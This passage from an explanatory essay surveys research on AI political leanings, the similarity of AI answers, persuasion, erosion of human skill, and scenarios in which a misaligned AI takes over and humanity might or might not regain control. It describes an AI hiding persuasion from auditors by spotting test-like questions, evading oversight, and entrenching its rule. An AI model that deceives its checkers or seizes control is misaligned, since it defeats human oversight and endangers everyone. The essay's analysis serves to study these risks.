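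Today's models share some political leanings. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six leading models three sets of political questions in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, and all six leaned left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play, seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but its lean was not statistically significant.

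But this lean changes easily with the person asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel told the models that the person was a conservative Republican, all six moved to the right of centre on survey questions that divide Americans by party. Before, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of these questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. A model that tells conservatives what they expect to hear won't turn them into progressives. Models from different countries also disagree. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models took the same side on only 8 of 24 topics, and that China's DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government while the others mostly opposed it.

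A shared political leaning is different from a shared plan. Most party politics would matter little to a misaligned AI's goals, but who can shut down a data centre might matter a great deal. Such an AI also might not need help from rival companies' systems. About 60 percent of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a hidden goal in one popular model could reach many people at once.

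A second opinion helps only if it could have differed from the first, so the number of independent sources matters. Suppose someone asks five advisers a yes-or-no question and follows the majority, and each adviser has a 10 percent chance of misleading them. If the advisers are independent, the majority misleads them less than 1 percent of the time. If all five are copies of one model and always fail together, the majority misleads them 10 percent of the time. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls a related danger "manufactured consensus", in which one AI voice makes an opinion seem more widely shared than it is.

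Researchers disagree about how similar AI systems are to one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to open-ended questions and found average similarities of 71 to 82 percent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same question look alike even when they contain different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers. But the original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this effect explains only part of the similarity.

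*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language it tested. Answers from the same model were also more alike (similarity score 0.857) than answers from different models (0.750). So consulting several companies' systems gives more varied answers than consulting one, but less varied answers than asking several people.

There is less evidence on long exposure. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships every day for five days. Their sense of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's agreement with an AI rose from 23 to 28.5 percent over a month, while their independent thinking stayed at about 7 percent.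 The AI was helping them reject false stories, so agreeing with it more often may have been sensible.

Other studies suggest that conversations with AI can affect more than opinions on one topic. In an experiment with 200 people, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to AI models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. If that habit lasted, people could gradually lose the friends who might have told them the AI was wrong. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes people and chatbots strengthening each other's false beliefs over long conversations, but all 19 users in the study had suffered fairly severe delusions, so they don't represent the public.

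It is unclear whether persuasion builds up with repetition. In the basic income study, the effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured also suggests that occasional persuasion wouldn't accumulate much. If each conversation moved opinion by 12.9 points, and about 15 percent of the total shift remained ten months later, then people who had one conversation every ten months would eventually be only about 2.2 points from their original view just before each new one. Someone who consults an AI every day might be affected far more, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

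According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before a conversation makes people harder to persuade. This result is more encouraging than the one with sponsored books, perhaps because people hold their political beliefs more firmly than their taste in novels.

Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the same questions and watching for changes. This should work against a company that quietly edits its chatbot's instructions, but would be less reliable against a misaligned AI that could tell when it was being checked. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked their models who was probably asking the survey questions, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, and many cited the multiple-choice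 format as the clue. The models seem to have been trying to please rather than to hide anything, but a misaligned AI could use the same clue to hide its persuasion. Auditors would be more likely to catch it if their questions looked like those of an ordinary user, such as a minister's assistant asking for five ways to cut hospital waiting times.

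## Whether humanity could regain lost control

People who survived under misaligned AI might later regain control, stay without it for a very long time, or die out. Their prospects would depend on what they could still do for themselves, how durable the AI's rule was, and whether they could keep getting land, food and energy.

According to Chin and colleagues, a group in control must be able to set and change its goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and helpers whose goals don't conflict too badly with its own. The family in the warm flat might agree with its neighbours that people should run the power plants again. They would still fail if their only news came from the AI, if nobody remembered how a turbine works, or if the machines guarding the plants served someone else.

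### Which outcomes leave a way back

A small group of survivors kept in a reserve would have little chance of regaining control, because the AI could watch everyone and would need nothing from them. They would survive only as long as the AI had a reason to keep them. People stored as data couldn't even try to escape, since only the AI could restart them.

People who were comfortable but had no say would also have little chance of regaining control. Nesov expects their situation to last, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the AI to be indifferent to people, predict extinction. None of them expects people to regain control from a mature superintelligence.

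People who survive because they are useful have something to bargain with, at least for a while. In Thompson's model, a patient AI can tax them forever, but in Mohseni's model their leverage shrinks over time, so they would have to use it early.

Humanity seems most likely to regain control if people keep their formal powers while AI steers how they use them, because courts, ministries and perhaps armies would still respond to human orders. Jedlička expects people to organise against such a loss of control, and Barnett thinks they could ask AI for a solution. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep losing control, since each loss weakens their means of resisting the next. Shulman doubts that people would keep partial control for long in either case.

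Humanity's chance of regaining control in a damaged world depends heavily on whether any hostile AI still works. If none does, the survivors will have an enormous amount to rebuild, and Kasirzadeh thinks they might be unable to do it. If some hostile AI systems still work, the war may continue, and Christiano considers war between AI systems the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover.

People who live comfortably under a misaligned AI would tend to have less chance of regaining control, because an AI that can feed everyone well without their help is probably also too strong for them to overthrow.

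### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the important date is when people trying to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so. That might happen years before an AI starts giving orders.

The essay gives three examples in which it is already too late, even though no AI rules yet. In one, a laboratory keeps a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the risk will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

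A country can pass the point of no return without noticing. Suppose that it would need ten years to train enough engineers to run its power grid without AI, and that in six years the AI systems will be strong enough to stop it from doing so. The country passed the point of no return four years ago. The lights are still on, the AI systems obey every order, and people answering an opinion poll would report nothing wrong. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, people's present influence, H, is still high, but Q, their chance of keeping or regaining it, has already collapsed.

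Kokotajlo dates the point of no return by what people working on AI risk can achieve, which is narrower than what humanity can achieve. A government that had ignored their warnings might still act after a frightening accident, so humanity's point of no return could come later than the one in the essay. Kokotajlo also allows that there may be no single day, and that a gradual loss may have begun years ago.

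The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, expects no dramatic warning that control is being lost. IST's *Q&A* on loss of control borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." This is a good reason to act before the danger is obvious. It doesn't show that humanity has already passed the point where it could regain control, because a society that could still recover might look the same to the people living in it as one that couldn't.

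### How reliance on AI erodes skill

One way to pass the point of no return is to forget how to do without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that each run from 0 to 1. Here H stands for people's skill, and D for the share of tasks they hand to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which happens only on the tasks people still do themselves (1 − D) and is slow when they have little skill to build on. The small number ε stands for what schools and manuals could teach people who had forgotten everything. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, respectively.

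A second equation describes how people delegate more work to the AI when its ability, K, exceeds their own skill and when others around them delegate too. As they delegate, their skill falls, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who started with a skill of about 0.8. Skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90, and to 0.045 at 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline, at a K of about 0.85, the critical threshold. The paradox in the paper's title is that a better AI can make the combined system of people and AI more fragile.

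The researchers estimated K by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by human experts' scores. K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold is real and these tests measure the right thing, AI crossed it more than three years ago.

There is much better evidence that unused skills fade than that they collapse at a threshold. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to four cases:

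| Skill | Decline | Time with the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Students' exam performance | 17% | 4 sessions |
| Finding growths in a colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks |
| Spatial memory of GPS users | 30% | 36 months |
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | about 240 months |

Each case gives one data point, and a curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point. The researchers also fitted learning and forgetting rates to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international school test, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but it used only the equation for skill. K appears only in the equation for delegation, so these data can't be used to test whether there is a threshold in K.

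Park and colleagues assumed the strength of social pressure, the share of tasks AI can do (70 percent), the value of ε, and the learning and forgetting rates in the main simulation. The threshold also comes from random variation in the simulation. In the equations without that variation, the state in which people keep all their skill is stable whenever K is below 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

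Their own equation doesn't support their most alarming claim, that removing the AI would not bring the skill back. They write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But with no AI, D is 0, so nobody forgets anything and skill can only grow. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.05, with ε at 0.01, skill takes about 78 steps to rise from 0.01 back to 0.5. Falling from 0.5 to 0.01 under full delegation takes about 130 steps, so recovery is quicker than the loss. In the supplement they give a figure of about 2,000 steps, but they seem to overlook that learning speeds up as skill returns.

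People in this model stay trapped because almost everyone has a reason to use a capable AI as long as one is available, so nobody practises. Forced practice helps, though less than the headline gain of 92 percent suggests. With K at 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raised skill from 0.16 to only about 0.31, and doing two-fifths raised it to 0.53. People could also move to skills that AI lacks, but this works only until AI acquires those too.

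### A threshold below which skill doesn't return

Removing AI really can fail in the model in Battu (2026), *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. Battu is concerned with people's capacity to handle unfamiliar problems, z, which they maintain by exploring, making mistakes and testing alternatives. If s is the amount of exploring they do, then in the main example

dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z,

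where η is the speed of rebuilding and ρ the speed of decay. The important part is z². If capacity halves, rebuilding falls to roughly a quarter, because people have lost the mentors, routines and shared knowledge that make practice useful. Decay only halves, so below some level it wins.

In Battu's example, η is 4, ρ is 1, and s falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 when people use it as much as possible. Solving the equation for different levels of use gives:

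| Use of AI | Capacity below which people slide towards zero | Capacity they settle at if they start above that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 58% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% or more | Any starting level | None |

If people use AI for everything until their capacity falls to 0.10 and then switch it off, they recover, because they are still above the threshold of 0.05. If they wait until capacity is 0.04, it keeps falling even after the AI is gone. They could still start to recover by deliberately exploring more, since raising s to 0.95 would lower the threshold to about 0.013. Apprenticeships and protected practice might therefore work where a ban on AI alone would not.

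None of these numbers comes from data, and Battu says they illustrate the mechanism. The threshold depends on the assumption that rebuilding becomes disproportionately harder as capacity falls. If rebuilding becomes disproportionately easier, recovery is smooth. The two papers give similar warnings but differ on whether people recover after the AI is switched off. Park and colleagues assume that learning is roughly proportional to existing skill and that forgetting stops when delegation stops, which is why people can recover in their equation but may not in Battu's.

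To test whether past use of AI affects how well people cope without it, Battu suggests giving several teams the same current access to AI but different histories of using it, then setting them an unfamiliar problem without it. The teams would do equally well if present access were all that mattered. Familiar work would be a poor test, because a team can keep doing it well while losing the ability to cope with anything new. Battu also expects AI to build people's capacity rather than erode it if it asks for their own diagnosis first or offers competing ideas.

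Institutions can lose expertise too. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that move their best analysts from one emergency to the next until nobody is left to plan ahead. Rebuilding that expertise would then have to compete for money with AI systems that already do the work faster. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can formally contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for important but less visible problems. These dates deserve little weight because they come from a model rather than the history of real ministries. Sahoo's remedy of giving long-term planning a protected budget seems sensible even if the dates are wrong.

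All three accounts describe how hard it would be for people to manage on their own once the AI stopped helping. They leave out the possibility that a misaligned AI with most of the power would stop people from trying.

### The case that AI rule could last

Human tyrannies end because rulers die, armies change sides, foreigners invade, or new technologies favour new ideas. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all these causes. An institution run by such systems might pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

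An AI ruler would not age, and it could store its goals exactly. Suppose it keeps 15 copies of them in different places, checks them every year, and restores any damaged copy to match the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage in a year, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is less than one in a trillion. A copy of a whole mind could also answer questions that its makers never thought of, which a written constitution can't do.

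Immortality alone might not keep dictators in power much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would last only about four more years if nobody aged. Loyal machines serving as soldiers and officials would probably make more difference, because they couldn't change sides, and defections are one of the main ways rulers fall.

The AI would also need to stop rivals from building weapons, competing institutions or independent colonies in space. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme method, in which one AI watches each person all the time. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost

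$10 × 8,760 hours × 8 billion ≈ $700 trillion a year,

or about seven times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, which would bring the bill down to somewhere between $2 trillion and $120 trillion in ten years. A much larger machine economy could easily pay it, and far less surveillance would probably be enough.

Lock-in could also happen in stages. A ruler might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use the time to make itself secure for centuries. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with some fixed chance of becoming stable each year will probably become stable eventually. The same reasoning applies to people waiting for an opportunity to regain control. Suppose that each year they have a 1 percent chance of regaining it and a 1 percent chance of dying out, while the AI has a 2 percent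 chance of making its rule permanent. They would then have a 25 percent chance of ever regaining control, and there would be about a 50 percent chance of one of the three outcomes happening within 17 years.

### How AI rule might fail

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible and explicitly don't discuss whether it would be possible after an AI takeover. Their argument assumes that someone has learned to build AI that reliably keeps the goals it was given. A misaligned AI exists because people failed to do this, and it might not know how to do it either. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, suggests that such an AI might consider designing its own successor too risky and might try to escape instead.

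An AI could avoid this problem for a time by making exact copies of itself. Copies of an AI that aims to make paperclips would share the same goal, but if the AI mainly aims to preserve itself or to receive rewards, each copy would seek its own survival or rewards, and the copies might fight.

Goals might also drift as an AI learns. If they are spread across many habits and associations, as they seem to be in people, new experience could alter them even if every file remained intact. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests remedies that include resetting systems to an earlier state, having less experienced copies check more experienced ones, and asking many copies to vote. At the extreme, the ruler could forbid new technology and new philosophy. This ban would be a serious sacrifice for an AI whose goal was to expand, but an AI whose only goal was safety might accept it.

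Finnveden and colleagues consider drift a less settled question than storage or defence. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless aliens interfere. Holden Karnofsky is more cautious. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

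The case for lock-in also requires one institution to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best few AI systems, about ten minds could decide almost everything. They might agree to divide the world between them, which would make it harder for humans to regain control, or they might fight. A war could kill people, but it could also give them a chance to regain control, particularly if one side needed human factories or soldiers.

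Recovery seems most plausible if some AI systems help people. An AI ruler that relies on millions of slightly different systems to run its mines and patrols can't be sure that none of them cares about people. A few sympathetic systems in the right places could pass on information, or fail to report a human project. But the ruler would have good reason to look for them, and the tests that help it prevent drift in values would also help it find them. Drift in the ruler's own values is no more dependable as a source of help, because it could remove a slight concern for people as easily as create one.

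### Responses to a partial loss of control

Published work on regaining control mostly deals with the early stages, when governments still function. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. It examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system.

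Vermeer concludes that none of three options for stopping a rogue AI is likely to be reliable. An electromagnetic pulse would have uncertain effects on the AI, and it could wreck infrastructure and provoke a nuclear war. The internet is hard to shut down completely, and societies depend on it. An AI built to hunt the rogue one remains speculative and might itself escape control. Vermeer therefore recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, and considers it most important to prevent one.

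The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade an AI, so it doesn't show that recovery is impossible. But the three measures it covers require working weapons, networks or loyal AI, so they would be of little use to people who had already lost control of those. The first two would also damage the systems that keep people alive. A population that lived comfortably under AI might reasonably refuse to accept a ruined world for a chance of freedom.

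Even working out who is attacking could be difficult. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible was a central problem. A government that blamed another country could start a war while the AI continued to spread. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) puts much of its emphasis on precautions, such as protecting the files containing a trained model and building a strong safety culture.

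*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies losses of control by severity and duration, which separates a brief failure that harms many people from a mild one that nobody can end. According to Chin and colleagues, the playbook also considers factors outside the AI itself: where people deploy it, what it is able to do there, and what they permit it to do. For example, an AI that schedules repairs at a power station doesn't need the ability to switch the station off. Such limits are much easier to set before people depend on the system than after.

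### Whether disempowerment would drift into extinction

People might also die out slowly, without an AI ever deciding to kill them. They need land, food and energy, and AI systems could use the land and energy more profitably. Sahoo expects investment to flow towards industries that serve machines, leaving those that serve people short of capital. Governments would send emergency relief whenever one of these industries visibly neared collapse, but would do nothing about the slower decline.

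How quickly this became dangerous would depend on how fast people's incomes grew compared with prices. Suppose people can afford ten times what they need to live, and demand from machines doubles the price of necessities every year. If incomes stay the same, people can no longer afford to live after a little more than three years. If incomes grow by 50 percent a year, they have eight years. If incomes double every year too, perhaps because people own shares in the machine economy, people are never priced out.

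People who own what they need don't have to outbid anyone for it. A farmer with a field and a well can refuse to sell, however much a data centre operator offers. But property tax could still force the farmer out legally. If a $1 million field doubles in price ten times, it will be worth about $1 billion, and a 1 percent tax will come to about $10 million a year. High prices would therefore push people towards extinction only if the state also refused to exempt owners like the farmer, or an AI ignored their rights.

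A single large rise in prices would probably not kill everyone. If people can afford ten times what they need and prices then rise a hundredfold, their combined income can still support a tenth of them, or 800 million people. This would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could carry on if prices stopped rising. If prices kept doubling every year forever, having fewer people to support would help only briefly. Even if the population fell to 80 million and the survivors shared everything that 8 billion had owned, the hundredfold increase in income per person would offset less than seven years of doubling.

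On Earth, that growth would soon reach a physical limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the planet receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. Machines that started at 20 terawatts and doubled their use every year would need all of it in about 13 years. Human bodies run on about 0.8 terawatts in total, so crops that turned 1 percent of sunlight into food would need 80 terawatts to feed everyone, or about a twentieth of 1 percent of the sunlight Earth receives. The machines could leave that farmland alone by moving most of their growth into space, but they would have to be made to do so.

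Like survival after a takeover, the drift argument therefore depends on whether the AI always wants more and whether it cares about people even slightly. But a slow decline leaves more time, so an AI that noticed people going hungry could stop the decline at any stage by reserving some land for them.

Even if the machines left people alone, people might not last as long as the AI's rule. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its ability to recover. An AI civilisation could survive years of darkness on nuclear power, but people need crops. If the risk stayed the same and nobody helped them, their chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would be

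0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An AI could reduce this risk by deflecting asteroids and storing food. People who could no longer do these things themselves would need it to keep protecting them for as long as it ruled.

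## Whether survival without control is a catastrophe

Suppose that a misaligned AI holds almost all power, and ten billion people live long, comfortable lives under its rule. Their medicine is excellent, nobody goes hungry, and together they own a billionth of the resources that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. If the cosmic endowment is 4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a billionth of it is four galaxies, or

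(4 × 10¹¹ stars) / (10¹⁰ people) = 40 stars per person.

People could judge a world where humans survive without control by the welfare of those now alive, the value of the whole long-term future, whether humanity governs itself, or an impartial concern for all minds, including those of AI systems. They would reach very different conclusions depending on which standard they used.

### The people alive now

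If the welfare of people now alive is all that matters, the outcome in the example might be better than the future most of us would otherwise have. Around 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence could presumably prevent many of those deaths. This standard is attractive because it concerns real people with something to lose, and it doesn't require weighing their lives against those of beings who may never exist.

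Whether the outcome is a catastrophe also depends on how the AI took control. If the takeover killed half of humanity, which is roughly Greenblatt's average estimate, the happiness of later generations would not compensate the people who died.

Some of the people building AI seem to think roughly this. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo recalls someone who builds AI at one of the big companies telling her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view. She had lived in the city for three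 weeks, so her estimate is probably more an impression than a measurement.

The American public is less keen on AI rule. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll of about 2,000 adults by Blue Rose Research, in which 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 65 percent rejected a world without work. The developer and the public may disagree less than they appear to. He was comparing AI rule with death, while they were probably comparing it with life as it is now, and the same person could hold both views.

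### The galaxies people would not get

Soares and Nesov regard the loss of the rest of the cosmic endowment as the main harm. The best argument for this view is that other galaxies could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives, which would matter as much as ours. If a future's value is proportional to its resources, the people in the example have lost 99.9999999 percent of what humanity could have had, and extinction would have taken only the remaining billionth. Soares told his critics that his main focus was "making the future of the physical universe wonderful".

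A commenter beneath *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care more about their families' survival, and compared an exaggerated warning of death to a climate activist falsely saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares guessed that people who say they care mainly about their own circle would, on reflection, find that they were mistaken. That is hard to test, and reflection could just as well move people the other way. Christiano wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, but he also considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable, whether it is 10 percent or 90 percent.

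The two standards differ most over how much risk to accept. Suppose people could either accept the outcome in the example or gamble on a future they control, with extinction if the gamble fails. If value is proportional to resources, they should gamble whenever the chance of success is above one in a billion. If only people now alive matter, and life under the AI is 95 percent as good as life under human control, they should gamble only when the chance is above 95 percent.

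Someone could also care about the long future but think that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. If value rises by one point with every tenfold increase in resources, starting from zero at a single star, the whole endowment of 4 × 10²⁰ stars is worth 20.6 points and four galaxies are worth 11.6. The people in the example would then keep 56 percent of the value. That figure depends on the arbitrary starting point, but the loss looks far smaller if value grows more slowly than resources.

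The proportional view also implies that a free humanity that never left the solar system, with one star instead of 400 billion, would have a future 400 billion times less valuable than the one in the example. Many people would reject that conclusion. Scott Alexander, an influential essayist, seems to share some of the thinking behind it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes his claim that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But anyone who would rather live in the small, free world must care about something besides the number of stars.

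In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people don't have to choose between the present and the long future yet, because backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best option for both. People would have to choose if an AI they could no longer stop offered them four galaxies in return for giving up the fight.

### Government by someone else

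Some people think humanity should make its own decisions even when someone else would make them better. A colony may want independence even if its foreign governor runs better hospitals than its own politicians would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans would make worse decisions than AI, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

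By this standard the example is a catastrophe, and owning more stars would not make up for it. It would be a less severe catastrophe if people governed their own four galaxies and only lacked a say over the rest.

Under a misaligned AI, people would lose the power to remove their government by acting together, because no number of them would be enough to remove the AI. This is one reply to the objection that an ordinary person would seem to lose very little, since hardly anyone governs anything today and a single vote among ten billion would almost never change a result.

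Mills reports that people who favour giving AI more authority often compare it with self-driving cars. Once the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. However, a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, while the people in the example have an excellent driver but no say in the destination.

Mills also reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up people's right to govern themselves through legitimate institutions. Williams (2026) doubts the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.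 I don't believe him*, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts the denial as consistent with Amodei's record, but thinks most AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence.

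Most of this debate is about aligned AI. Parekh explains that Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AI should rule even at humans' expense, from "handoverism", the view that humans should put their own interests first but may serve them best by putting aligned AI in charge. Someone could welcome a handover to aligned AI and still fear being ruled by an AI with goals nobody intended.

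Several of Teslo's objections apply to both kinds of ruler. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her further point that permanently transferring authority could take away later generations' choices. In the example, a child born a thousand years from now could never vote out the government, even if they inherited forty stars.

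Torres's more practical criticism concerns *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent AI safety researchers that ends with people willingly giving power to trustworthy AI systems. Torres argues that its supporters haven't thought through how this transition would happen when almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want it. A tiny group would be building everyone else's future without involving them, which Torres says could lead to war, though Torres advocates only debate and persuasion. In the poll that Teslo reports, 68 percent of respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions, which partly supports Torres's argument. But about four in ten did not reject living in a world run by AI, so opposition is much less widespread than Torres claims, at least in the United States.

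### The value of an AI civilisation

If AI minds matter too, the other 3,999,999,996 galaxies are not necessarily wasted. When the English aristocracy lost influence, many of the people outside it, who were the majority, eventually gained. Humans might similarly be a small minority in a civilisation of AI minds that live well. On this view, a mind matters if it can feel, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Parents accept that their children will pursue goals of their own, and people could accept the same from AI systems that behaved peacefully.

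Let v be the value that AI creates with its resources, as a fraction of what humanity would have created with them. The value of the whole example, as a fraction of what humanity could have achieved with the entire endowment, is then about

10⁻⁹ + v.

If v is only 0.01, the AI's part of the universe is worth ten million times as much as the human part, but if v is 0, only what people do with their four galaxies has value.

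Yudkowsky and Soares also care about all minds, but expect v to be close to zero. They think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares tells a story about an AI that kills everyone and then fills galaxies with humanlike puppets, which give endlessly complex performances that nobody is there to enjoy. He and Yudkowsky would like humanity to share the universe with alien civilisations one day, but a mind that doesn't value variety might leave no room for them.

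The AI in the example gives slightly more reason for hope than the one in Soares's story. If it keeps ten billion people happy because it cares about minds in general, it might create other happy minds too. But it might only be keeping a promise or preserving humans as a curiosity. Its treatment of a billionth of the universe is weak evidence of what it does with the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Impartial concern for all minds gives little support to this idea, because killing eight billion humans would be an enormous harm. The case for accepting an AI takeover is much stronger if humans survive and live well.

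Impartial concern can even count against human control. If people kept all the galaxies and filled them with conscious AI servants whom they treated cruelly, the future in the example might be better. People could also make their present moral mistakes permanent. An article from the research organisation Forethought argues that if people do hand over control, they should choose AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, instead of preserving 21st-century moral beliefs. If people survived without control, they would get such an AI only by luck.

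The public seems less impartial, since 72 percent of respondents in the Blue Rose poll opposed legal rights for AI. But this doesn't show that they would be indifferent to its suffering, since many people who wouldn't give dogs property rights still object to cruelty toward them.

A related dispute is whether humanity's successors could be "us". Sauchelli suggests that if only superintelligent AIs survive, that might not always count as our extinction. Torres objects to replacement even when it starts with people changing themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term hides a more common ambition in Silicon Valley, which is for people to become the posthumans who replace our species, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. But Nesov thinks a good future must leave people free to become far more capable beings. If the AI in the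 example let the ten billion people upgrade themselves without limit, and most did, Nesov would probably consider the outcome better and Torres would probably consider it worse.

### Contentment that an AI arranged

An AI powerful enough to give people good lives could also make them content with bad ones. For example, a woman might want to be an architect in a world where AI designs every building. She might be equally happy whether the AI let her design a house for a real family, showed her convincing pictures of a family living in a house that it never built, or steered her, over ten years of friendly conversation, toward wanting to be a gardener instead.

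If welfare is just feeling good, she is equally well off in all three cases. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged this idea by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. The pictures of the house likewise give the woman only the feeling of getting what she wanted. The gardening case is harder to judge. If welfare means getting what one wants, she has that now, but only because the AI changed what she wants.

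Parents, teachers and friends also change what people want, usually without making them worse off. One test of whether an AI's influence has made someone worse off is whether she would still approve after learning what the AI had done. In the experiment with sponsored books, most people who had preferred their book to a dollar still did after the researchers explained the trick. Hidden steering can therefore leave people with something they are glad to have. The test would be much less useful if the AI could also steer how she reacted to the explanation.

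It may be better to ask what else an AI could have made a person content with by the same method. If it could just as easily have made her content to live in a cupboard, her contentment is no evidence that her life is good.

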